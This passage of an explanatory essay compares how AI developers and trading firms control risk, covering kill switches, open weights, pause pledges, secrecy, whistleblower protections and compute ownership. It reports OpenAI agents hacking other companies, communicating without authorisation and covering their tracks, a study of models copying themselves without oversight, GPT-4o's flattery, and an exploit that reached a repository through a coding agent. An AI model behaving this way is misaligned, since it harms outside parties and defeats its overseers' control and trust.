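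A finished model can cause harm even if only employees use it. If it works as an agent, it might change the company's code, start other programs or copy files. Closing the public service would not affect it, and stopping one copy might leave others running. The European rule that a trading firm must know which algorithm sent each order would be useful here, because a developer can't stop every agent without a record of which ones are running and what each is allowed to do.

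The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it gives a model to staff broadly. It also noted that Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover internal use. The June order restricted use inside Anthropic only by barring foreign employees. As Anthropic described it, the order concerned access, so it would not have prevented American staff from using the models or the company from training successor models.

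### Why open weights leave no switch

Quartz (2026) reported that DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models in April 2026 under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them with very few conditions. DeepSeek could close its own app as quickly as Anthropic closed Fable 5, but copies on other people's computers would keep running, and nobody would have to install a safer version if DeepSeek published one.

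Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. They can also retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards, as the think tank CFG warns in *Beyond the binary*. If users find a dangerous jailbreak, the developer cannot watch for it or ban the people who use it. The developer must therefore find every serious problem before release.

There are still good reasons to release weights. CFG credits open models with enabling research, broadening access to powerful tools and encouraging innovation, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions significant advantages for research and industry. Outside researchers can examine a model directly without asking its developer's permission, and a hospital that runs its own copy keeps it when a government and a company have a dispute. After the Fable suspension, two leading French politicians called the ban a wake-up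 call and urged support for European developers such as Mistral. A kill switch protects the public only if whoever controls it uses it well, and open weights help guard against its misuse.

Supporters can add that a closed model's kill switch provides only a limited delay. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. But even a few months may matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to companies that maintain critical infrastructure so that they could find and repair weaknesses before others had similar tools. A developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take it back once published. This favours delay for a model that may be close to a dangerous threshold, but it is a much weaker argument against releasing one that adds little to what people can already download.

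Developers without a trading parent also release open weights. By August 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, several Chinese companies were doing so, and Meta had released one open-weight model and planned to release the weights of a flagship. DeepSeek is unusual because its founder also runs a business that must by law be able to stop its programs at once. DeepSeek did not carry that practice over to its AI models, and could not have done so while publishing their weights.

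### Pledges to pause

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a trading firm's preset limit is a promise to pause if a model reaches a dangerous threshold before adequate protections exist. Both work by settling the decision early, before a trader who is losing money is tempted to wait for prices to recover, or a developer with an impressive new model is tempted to decide that the threshold was too strict.

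The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the changes it made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the institute's reviewers said such retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

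AI developers can argue that if a careful developer pauses, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public could end up worse off. A trading firm can't make this argument, because when it halts a faulty strategy, its rivals may take the profit but the market is no more dangerous. The difficulty with acting alone is real, but the argument also gives every developer a reason to continue, since each can regard itself as the careful one. Trading regulators avoid the problem by imposing limits on all brokers at once.

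Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each endorsed a collective pause as an option. According to the institute, a pause would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same terms, which others could verify. None of them promised to go first. The proposals also did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and a trading limit without those three things could not stop an order.

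The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so in practice xAI's thresholds do not bind. Knight's $2 million account limit had the same defect. Revising a limit can be reasonable, because early thresholds were partly guesses. But under RTS 6, a trading firm that wants to exceed its limit must treat the case as temporary and exceptional and have its risk staff check it. The AI developers instead changed the policy itself, just as their models were becoming more capable.

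### What an automatic trigger could measure

An automatic halt needs a number that changes quickly when something goes wrong. Trading firms can use profit and loss, but a language model can do harm without affecting its developer's accounts, and the harm may come late. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to attack a computer network may wait months before trying it.

A developer could count how often its filters flag requests as dangerous, but false alarms would hide changes in rare harms. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of those and also flags 0.1% of harmless requests would raise about 90 true alarms and 100,000 false ones. If the number of dangerous requests doubled, total alarms would rise by only about 90, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 300. A halt based on this total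 would either miss the change or go off so often that staff learned to ignore it, as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

Limits on individual accounts are more promising. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and if the developer suspended an account after three attempts, the attacker would have a 19% chance of success. Attackers can open new accounts and learn from their failures, so the real benefit would be smaller. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks, and this data would also help it connect attempts by the same attacker.

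Agents are easier to limit because they take actions that a program can count. A developer or customer could cap how much an agent spends, how many files it deletes and how many messages it sends in an hour, and suspend it at the cap until a person has reviewed its actions. These checks could work much as they do for trading orders, provided the agent cannot change them. They would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, which consisted entirely of text that many users liked.

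## Secrecy, compartmentalised research and speaking up

Secrecy mostly protects the trading firm itself, while limits and kill switches also protect other traders. Trading firms control what their employees may see, say and take to a new job, and AI developers have adopted several of the same controls. Compartmentalisation, or giving each employee only the information their job requires, makes a powerful model harder to steal. But it also means fewer people can notice if the model is dangerous, and the contracts that protect secrets can discourage those people from warning anyone.

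### Why a copied strategy loses its value

A trading strategy earns money by acting on a wrong price, and each trade pushes the price closer to the right one. Suppose a share is $1 too cheap, every 1,000 shares bought raise its price by one cent, and every buyer pays the final price. If only one firm has noticed, it makes the most money by buying 50,000 shares, which halves the gap to 50 cents and earns the firm $25,000.

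If a rival learns the strategy, and each firm buys the most profitable amount given what the other buys, each will buy about 33,300 shares. The gap will shrink to about 33 cents and each firm will make about $11,100, which is 56% less than the first firm made alone. With *n* firms, each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)², so if ten firms knew the strategy, each would make about $830.

Firms that copy a strategy also avoid paying for the research behind it, including the ideas that failed. Trading firms therefore have employees sign confidentiality agreements that continue after they leave, and limit which code each employee can read. Many also use non-competes, which bar a departing employee from working for a competitor, commonly for six months to two years. The firm usually pays at least a salary during that period, while much of what the employee knows goes out of date. Passwords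 can protect files, but a trader who leaves still remembers ideas, and the firm's last resort is a lawsuit if he uses them elsewhere.

### Jane Street's lawsuit against Millennium

In February 2024 two Jane Street traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left for Millennium Management, a hedge fund firm. Jane Street sued them and Millennium that April, accusing them of taking a secret strategy. The firm said it had never before taken legal action against a former employee.

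Jane Street said in its *Amended Complaint* (2024) that it had begun studying the market in question in 2018 and that its own staff at first doubted the findings. In 2023 it risked substantial capital on trades to test the idea. The team grew from five people to about twenty-five. If this account is accurate, much of the strategy's value lay in knowing that an improbable idea worked, and a copier would get that knowledge without doing the research or risking the capital.

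American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so Jane Street listed the steps it takes. Everyone at the firm signs a confidentiality agreement, and the firm restricts access to its most sensitive data, strategies and algorithms. It does not usually require non-competes, because of what it calls its open and collaborative culture. The two traders could therefore join a competitor immediately, and Jane Street had to show they were using its secrets there.

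Jane Street's evidence was circumstantial. It said its profits from the strategy had fallen by 50% and that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). That is close to the 56% in the example above, but profits can fall for many reasons. Schadewald called it "not only wrong, but impossible" that the pair had cost Jane Street more than $150 million in two months, and said they had made about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April (Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024)). In the example, the copier earns $11,100 and costs the first firm $13,900. Losses nearly forty times the copier's gains would need further explanation. Defence lawyers later said that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the traders left (Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate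 Fight With Millennium* (2024)).

Going to court also put the secret at risk. The judge refused to stop the traders from using the strategy during the case. To win damages, Jane Street would have had to describe the strategy to the people it accused of stealing it, which its lawyer called "devastating" in a letter quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute*. At a hearing a week after the suit began, it emerged by accident that the strategy involved options in India and had earned $1 billion. The parties settled that December on undisclosed terms (Claims Journal (2024)), so no court decided whether the strategy was a trade secret or whether anyone had stolen it.

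The publicity drew the attention of India's market regulator, which in 2025 temporarily banned Jane Street from trading there and ordered it to put about $550 million in escrow, according to The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* (2025). Jane Street denies manipulating the market. Whether or not it did, secrecy had kept competitors away from the strategy and may also have kept a regulator from asking about it.

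### Separate teams and shared code

Trading firms differ in how much they hide from their own staff. Millennium divides its money among several hundred teams that keep their strategies from one another, so a trader who leaves can take only one team's ideas. Each team is paid mainly according to its own profits, so it has little reason to help the others. But several teams may make the same bet without knowing it, so someone at the centre has to see every team's positions, even without knowing the reasons for them.

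Other firms let their staff see nearly everything but share nothing with outsiders. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies let its researchers read the source code of its main trading system, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Any of them could find a mistake in a colleague's work, but could also leave knowing how the whole system worked, so the firm relied on strict contracts. Jane Street is closer to this model, although it restricts its most sensitive material. A firm can let everyone read its code without letting everyone change it. Two Sigma's database was weak because people who could read it could also change it.

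AI has made Jane Street slightly less secretive. Its executives told The Wall Street Journal, for *Secretive Wall Street powerhouse Jane Street seizes the AI spotlight* (2026), that they had never set out to build a secretive firm and that many of its people were simply uncomfortable in public. The firm now wants AI start-ups and researchers to notice it. After it agreed to invest in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, it surprised CoreWeave by asking for a press release. It has publicised its investments but not its strategies.

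### Restrictions at AI developers

OpenAI began as a research lab where staff could see most of one another's work. By July 2025 it had moved towards compartmentalising its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Employees could work only on projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". Those building the o1 model, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues also admitted to the project. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

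SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had allegedly trained R1 partly on ChatGPT's output. If the report is right, DeepSeek helped prompt OpenAI to become more secretive, even though DeepSeek publishes its own methods.

The tents did not cover most of OpenAI's code. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work (AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026)). The code's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain its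 models' weights.

*Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the shared repository in under 72 hours. They linked two flaws with help from Anthropic's Claude models and reached the repository through an employee's coding agent. They submitted one harmless proposed change and stopped without reading the code. Coding agents often have broad, lasting access, so limiting what an employee can read protects little unless the limit also applies to the employee's agent.

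A month later, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' planned visits to Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. He has not been convicted. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI therefore had partial compartments in late 2026 and was still building them.

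Anthropic has described a stricter principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that the company shared each of its methods for training models more efficiently only with the people who needed to know it. Very few employees could therefore leak all of the methods, though many could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. The controls Anthropic announced in May 2025 mainly concerned the weights, and it is less clear how widely its researchers now share their methods.

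Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff in Britain on paid non-competes of up to a year. California does not enforce such clauses against employees, so OpenAI and Anthropic, both based there, cannot rely on them for most of their researchers. In November 2025 the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes. A non-compete can keep a safety researcher from joining another developer for a year, which is a long time in AI, but it does not stop anyone from raising concerns.

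### What fewer eyes do to safety

One reason to restrict access to a model's weights and training methods is that they could be stolen. A thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model, and a thief with the training methods can build a similar model more cheaply. Each additional person with access adds to the risk, because they might take a bribe, click on a bad link or talk too freely.

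Each person with access to a secret project might leak it, but might also notice a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the project and a 1% chance of spotting a hidden danger and reporting it. If 500 people have access and act independently, there is a 39% chance of a leak and a 99% chance that someone reports the danger. With only 20 people, those chances fall to 2% and 18%.

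The result depends heavily on who the 20 people are. If they were safety specialists who each had a 10% chance of spotting the danger, the chance of a report would be 88%. A developer can therefore keep most of the security benefit while admitting a few more people, provided it chooses them for their ability to find faults. These figures assume that people act independently, but colleagues on a secret project hear the same arguments, face the same deadline and may hold shares in the same company, so the true chance of a report is probably lower.

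The danger is greatest with a model that only the developer's staff use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, that a company might hide its most advanced systems from the public and from most of its own employees. The few safety experts inside the project would then have to catch every serious problem without help from the rest of the field. He also feared that a small group controlling such a system could gain enormous power before anyone else knew enough to object.

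Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also used to work at OpenAI, had made the security case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American developers protected their secrets so poorly that they were in effect handing them to China, and that theft would destroy the lead that might otherwise give a careful developer time to work on safety. This is a strong argument for guarding weights and training methods, but a much weaker one for hiding a model's existence, its test results or the accidents it has caused, because a thief cannot build a model from those. Some test results could help an attacker, but a developer can withhold those details and still disclose the main finding.

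OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this distinction. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies that summer, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. The worst case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Their report on what they called a "brief" investigation gave the public a better idea of how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. OpenAI could let the researchers in without publishing its weights, but it had to trust a few outsiders with sensitive information, and it decided who they were and what they saw.

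### What DeepSeek publishes and what it keeps

Unlike the trading firms, DeepSeek gives away its weights and methods. In his 2024 interview with Yu, Liang Wenfeng said that the company loses nothing by publishing. He called open source more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said it earns respect and helps attract talented people. He also wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models, so that China would have its own technical community and contribute to research it had long borrowed. He promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, and it was still releasing weights two years later.

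Liang can keep his trading methods secret and publish his AI training methods without contradiction. A trading strategy earns a firm less when a second firm uses it, but a training method works just as well when ten developers use it. A developer can still lose revenue if rivals use its method to undercut its prices. DeepSeek had little revenue to lose, because High-Flyer funded it and Liang said he priced access to the models only slightly above cost. He accepted that "there are no secrets in technology", but added that copying takes time and money.

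He is just as open inside the company. DeepSeek had no separate departments, and the meeting rooms in the middle of its office had doors on both sides so that anyone could wander in. If the company still works this way, an employee who worries about a model should have no trouble learning about it.

DeepSeek has been much less open about risk. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks, meaning dangers to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek did not publish the results, and the newspaper could not establish what the evaluation covered or when it took place (Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). Sarah Sun, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, suggested that Chinese companies avoid publicising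 risks because regulators and investors are wary of models that seem dangerous. She said American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money.

The Future of Life Institute also found that DeepSeek published neither the system prompts for its deployed models nor a detailed account of how it wants them to behave. DeepSeek did include safety tests in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, and rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with an older version of GPT-4o. Those tests dealt mostly with harmful answers and attempts to get round safeguards, and cannot replace an evaluation of catastrophic risks.

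Open weights let outsiders test DeepSeek's models themselves, which supporters can argue makes the company's own evaluation unnecessary. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory singled out versions of V3 and R1 in a study warning that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight, and anyone can download both models to check the finding. That is an advantage over a closed model, but outsiders can start only after release, when DeepSeek can no longer recall the weights, and their tests cannot show what the company knew when it decided to release them.

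### Agreements that discourage reports

Confidentiality agreements can also hide wrongdoing, and American regulators have limited how financial firms may use them. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to hinder a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act over an agreement's wording without showing that it stopped anyone from coming forward.

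D. E. Shaw, a large quantitative hedge fund, paid $10 million in September 2023 to settle charges under this rule, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. New employees had agreed not to give confidential information to anyone outside the firm, with no exception for the SEC. To receive deferred pay, many departing employees also had to declare that they had not complained to any government agency.

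The SEC found a similar declaration at Two Sigma in January 2025. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025) explains that the declaration could identify whistleblowers and deter others who feared losing payments after they left. An employee who had already gone to the SEC would have to lie, refuse to sign or reveal the complaint. The $90 million penalty also covered the firm's failure to fix its models, so it does not show how much the SEC would have fined the firm for the declaration alone.

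Two Sigma left a known flaw in its models for four years. When a firm does this, it is very important that someone tells a regulator, but Two Sigma's exit paperwork made that less likely. The firm says it reported the problem to the SEC itself in 2023.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI had used a comparable agreement with much more money at stake. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former employees in May 2024 that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise.

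That July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They said the company had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. Rule 21F-17 is meant to prevent such requirements. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make these disclosures.

Even a strict reading of the rule would protect few warnings about AI, because it covers only possible breaches of securities law. An employee who thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have no breach of law to report. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many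 of the risks were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who warns the authorities that the developer's work seriously endangers the public by creating a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The danger need not be illegal, which was the thirteen's main request. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has passed similar provisions.

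The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. When research is compartmentalised, those employees may not have access to a project, and an engineer who comes across a danger there while doing other work may not be covered. In August 2026 Congress was still considering federal protections, and Sayidali and her co-authors wanted those to be broader.

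### Dissent at OpenAI in 2026

AI researchers are far more outspoken than traders. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are so scarce that they can criticise their employers in public and keep their jobs. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped turn OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. This informal freedom may do more for safety than most written policies, but it depends on the job market and protects famous researchers best.

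In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. Both said OpenAI had told them they were dismissed for their dealings with outside safety groups, and Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT staff to revoke that access.

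OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with their recommendations to its safety leaders, including continued work with outside researchers.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is mostly information that OpenAI considers sensitive. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But mishandling secrets is also a plausible reason to give for dismissing a critic, and colleagues who cannot see the evidence may decide it is safer to stay quiet. An independent review of the three cases would help OpenAI if its account is accurate.

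SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their account is right, because METR is a nonprofit, not a public authority. Company policy could protect staff in such cases. The Future of Life Institute scored developers' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. It gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind full marks for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies. It gave OpenAI zero on that point, about three months before the dismissals became public.

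### DeepSeek's missing policy

The institute grouped its 29 points into five categories and averaged the category scores. Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the nine developers promised to keep watching for retaliation after an investigation ends. Meta's score is partly based on a policy that only its staff can read. At the same time, the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach, against a former executive who had written a critical memoir.

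DeepSeek scored 0.0 because the institute found no public whistleblower policy and awards no points where it finds no information. DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have an internal policy that the institute did not see. The institute also found no record of whistleblowers, retaliation, disputes over confidentiality agreements or leaks at DeepSeek. That could mean employees are content or that they are afraid to speak, and Liang's habit of leaving company rules unwritten makes it harder to tell which. DeepSeek's researchers can walk into almost any meeting, but the company has published no procedure for taking a concern to someone other than the people who run it.

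## Owned computing power and internal funding

Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies and take money from investors. Like employees, these companies and investors can question what a developer is doing, and they can do so before supplying more chips or money. High-Flyer owned its chips and funded DeepSeek itself, so for about three years DeepSeek had almost no cloud companies or outside investors to answer to.

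### Building Fire-Flyer 2

In 2021, after experiments on a predecessor, High-Flyer built a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 from 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which Liang Wenfeng co-wrote, describes how it works. Nvidia's ready-made machine, the DGX-A100, had eight chips on a very fast internal link and nine network cards. High-Flyer's engineers bought a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary server slots, and gave each machine eight chips and one network card. By their measurements, each machine delivered 83% of the DGX's performance on a basic arithmetic test for 60% of the price, and drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200.

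High-Flyer also saved money on the network. A DGX cluster of the same size would have needed 1,320 switches, the devices that pass data between machines. High-Flyer needed only 122 because it divided the machines into two zones with few links between them and sent stored data and training traffic over the same cables. In the paper's relative units, the servers cost 11,250 instead of 19,000, and the network cost 350 instead of 4,000. The whole cluster cost about half as much as Nvidia's design, and roughly a third of the saving came from the network.

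In exchange, the engineers had to write a lot of software. During training, each chip calculates adjustments to the model from its own share of the data, and the cluster must add these together. Nvidia's standard program did this slowly on the cheaper machines. High-Flyer's replacement does the adding on the machines' ordinary processors while the A100s do other work. It moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between machines, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's. Several dozen programmers worked on the cluster's software, which An and colleagues say cost a fraction of what the servers did.

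The builders produced these figures themselves and chose an expensive Nvidia design for the comparison. The saving is still believable because most of it comes from leaving parts out.

Another program shares the cluster among researchers. It can interrupt any job, which then saves its progress and resumes later. An and colleagues say this keeps 99% of the chips busy. Training jobs also save their progress about every five minutes in case a chip breaks. DeepSeek could therefore pause a training run on this cluster while losing almost no work, but no supplier or investor was in a position to ask it to.

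### From price forecasts to language models

A trading firm has ordinary reasons to own its chips. It uses them constantly, and An and colleagues estimate that renting from a cloud company for about two years can cost as much as buying a cluster. Owning chips also keeps the firm's strategies off other companies' machines. Once it has bought the chips, the firm can put spare ones to a new use without raising outside money, as High-Flyer did with language models.

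The engineers had chosen the cheaper A100s for models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as image recognisers, which need relatively little memory. A large language model does not fit on one chip, so several chips each hold part of it and constantly exchange data. The engineers had left room for bridges to join the chips in pairs, and they installed them when, in their words, "the LLM era arrived". The bridges were useful but unreliable, and their faults accounted for about 43% of chip errors over a year. Going from 40 chips to 640 on the improved cluster made each training step of an early DeepSeek model about twelve times faster.

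High-Flyer also benefited from buying early, because Fire-Flyer 2 was already running when the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in 2022. The American government could slow DeepSeek's purchases of new chips, but it could not control those already installed. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the company's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with the first export rules.

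The computing cluster and the engineers who ran it are the best-documented resources DeepSeek got from High-Flyer. They made DeepSeek possible, but they are not a form of risk control.

### How long a cluster takes to reach the legal thresholds

Some legislators use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how capable it will be, because they can set a legal threshold before anyone has tested the model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

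An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that peak. The whole of Fire-Flyer 2 would then do

10,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 8 million seconds, or 93 days. It would need ten times as long, about two and a half years, to reach 10²⁶.

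The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. A developer that offers such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

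Under California law, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a report with each such model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Whether it must also publish a frontier safety framework depends on its revenue.

A trading firm's 2021 cluster could therefore have crossed the European threshold in three months. It probably would not have crossed the Californian one, because few companies would commit all their chips to one model for the two and a half years required. DeepSeek has more capacity now. 虎嗅网's commentary on its funding, *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), cites a December 2025 estimate of about 20,000 H800s or their equivalent, although a person close to the company's chip purchases said the usable amount was far smaller. Running at 40% of their peak of about 990 trillion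 operations a second each, 20,000 H800s would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 15 days and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ in less than five months. A real run would take longer, because DeepSeek also needs chips for experiments and for answering users.

Both laws rely mainly on the developer to count its own operations. A regulator could check the count against a cloud company's billing records, but no outsider keeps such records for a private cluster. Electricity use wouldn't reveal much either, since Fire-Flyer 2 draws only a little over 3 megawatts.

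An efficient developer can also stay below a threshold honestly. Training computation is commonly estimated as six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek has said that V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek has worked on both lowering hardware costs and improving training methods. Lower hardware costs bring a developer closer to a threshold, because the same money buys more operations, while better methods let it reach the same ability with fewer operations.

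### Jane Street rents as well as owns

Fire-Flyer 2 is small by today's standards, even for a trading firm. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* reports that Jane Street owns a data centre in Texas and is planning another. Hudson River Trading trains its models inside a Norwegian mountain, where fjord water cools the chips.

Jane Street now rents on a large scale too. In April 2026 it committed about $6 billion to renting chips from the cloud company CoreWeave and bought $1 billion of its shares at $109 each. CoreWeave (2026) quoted one of its executives as saying that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab". The executive had reason to praise a major customer, but the amount of computing supports the comparison. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, $6 billion would pay for 1.5 billion chip-hours, enough to run about 34,000 chips continuously for five years. Even if the chips were no faster than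 H800s, they could do about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, or twenty times California's threshold.

Neither law would treat a price-forecasting model of that size as a frontier model, because both cover only models that can do a wide range of tasks. That exclusion seems right while the model only trades, but it also means that a trading firm can own or rent enough computing power for a frontier model, and hire people able to train one, without giving AI regulators any reason to notice. High-Flyer was in that position on a smaller scale before it announced DeepSeek.

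AI developers buy even more computing power. Meta has contracts with CoreWeave worth $35 billion up to 2032, and OpenAI has committed about $12 billion over five years (The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026)). CoreWeave is only one of their suppliers. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans for 10 gigawatts of data centres in the United States, more than 3,000 times the power Fire-Flyer 2 draws.

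Jane Street can easily afford its CoreWeave commitment. Blockworks reports that the firm made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate the commitment equals less than eight weeks' profit. OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion in the same quarter and has to keep raising money from outsiders.

### Who can see or slow a developer

A cloud provider knows how many chips a developer is using and for how long, and it can refuse to supply more. It usually does not know what the developer is training, and a provider with a contract worth billions has little desire to find out. CoreWeave would find it especially hard to be strict with Jane Street, which is a large customer and one of its five largest shareholders.

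Investors see a company's accounts and plans before they pay. They may also ask for a seat on the board, a veto over some decisions, or the right to pay in instalments as the company meets agreed goals. A board can dismiss the chief executive and demand reports from them. Large customers can ask for test results or a security audit before they sign a contract, and can later take their business elsewhere.

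Few of these people are looking for dangerous capabilities. An investor is more likely to ask when a model will make money than whether it could help someone build a weapon. But they sometimes find safety problems. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns shares in it, found the weakness that led to the suspension of Fable 5.

Until 2026 DeepSeek had very few such outsiders. It trained on its own machines, so no cloud provider could refuse to renew a contract. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that all its funding came from High-Flyer's balance sheet, so no outside shareholder could appoint a director or ask for a report. High-Flyer's clients could have withdrawn their savings from its funds if they disliked the AI project, but they had no say in how the firm spent fees they had already paid. DeepSeek's customers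 also had little influence, because the company charged low prices and did not depend on the revenue, and a dissatisfied customer could download the model and run it without DeepSeek.

Chinese regulators kept their authority over the public chatbot regardless of who owned the chips, but only people who worked for Liang were in a position to object to anything that happened before release.

### The case for doing without investors

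Some of these outsiders might have made DeepSeek less careful had they been involved. Investors usually want growth, and a developer that needs to raise money soon has a strong reason to release an impressive model first, while one funded by trading profits can wait.

DeepSeek behaved differently from companies with investors to please. It stayed out of video generation, launched few products and charged low prices, though by 2026 these were well above cost. 虎嗅网 quotes Liang as saying that they would recover the cost of the hardware in ten months. He kept to this narrow focus even when raising money. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who heard him tell investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to work only on things that made its models more intelligent.

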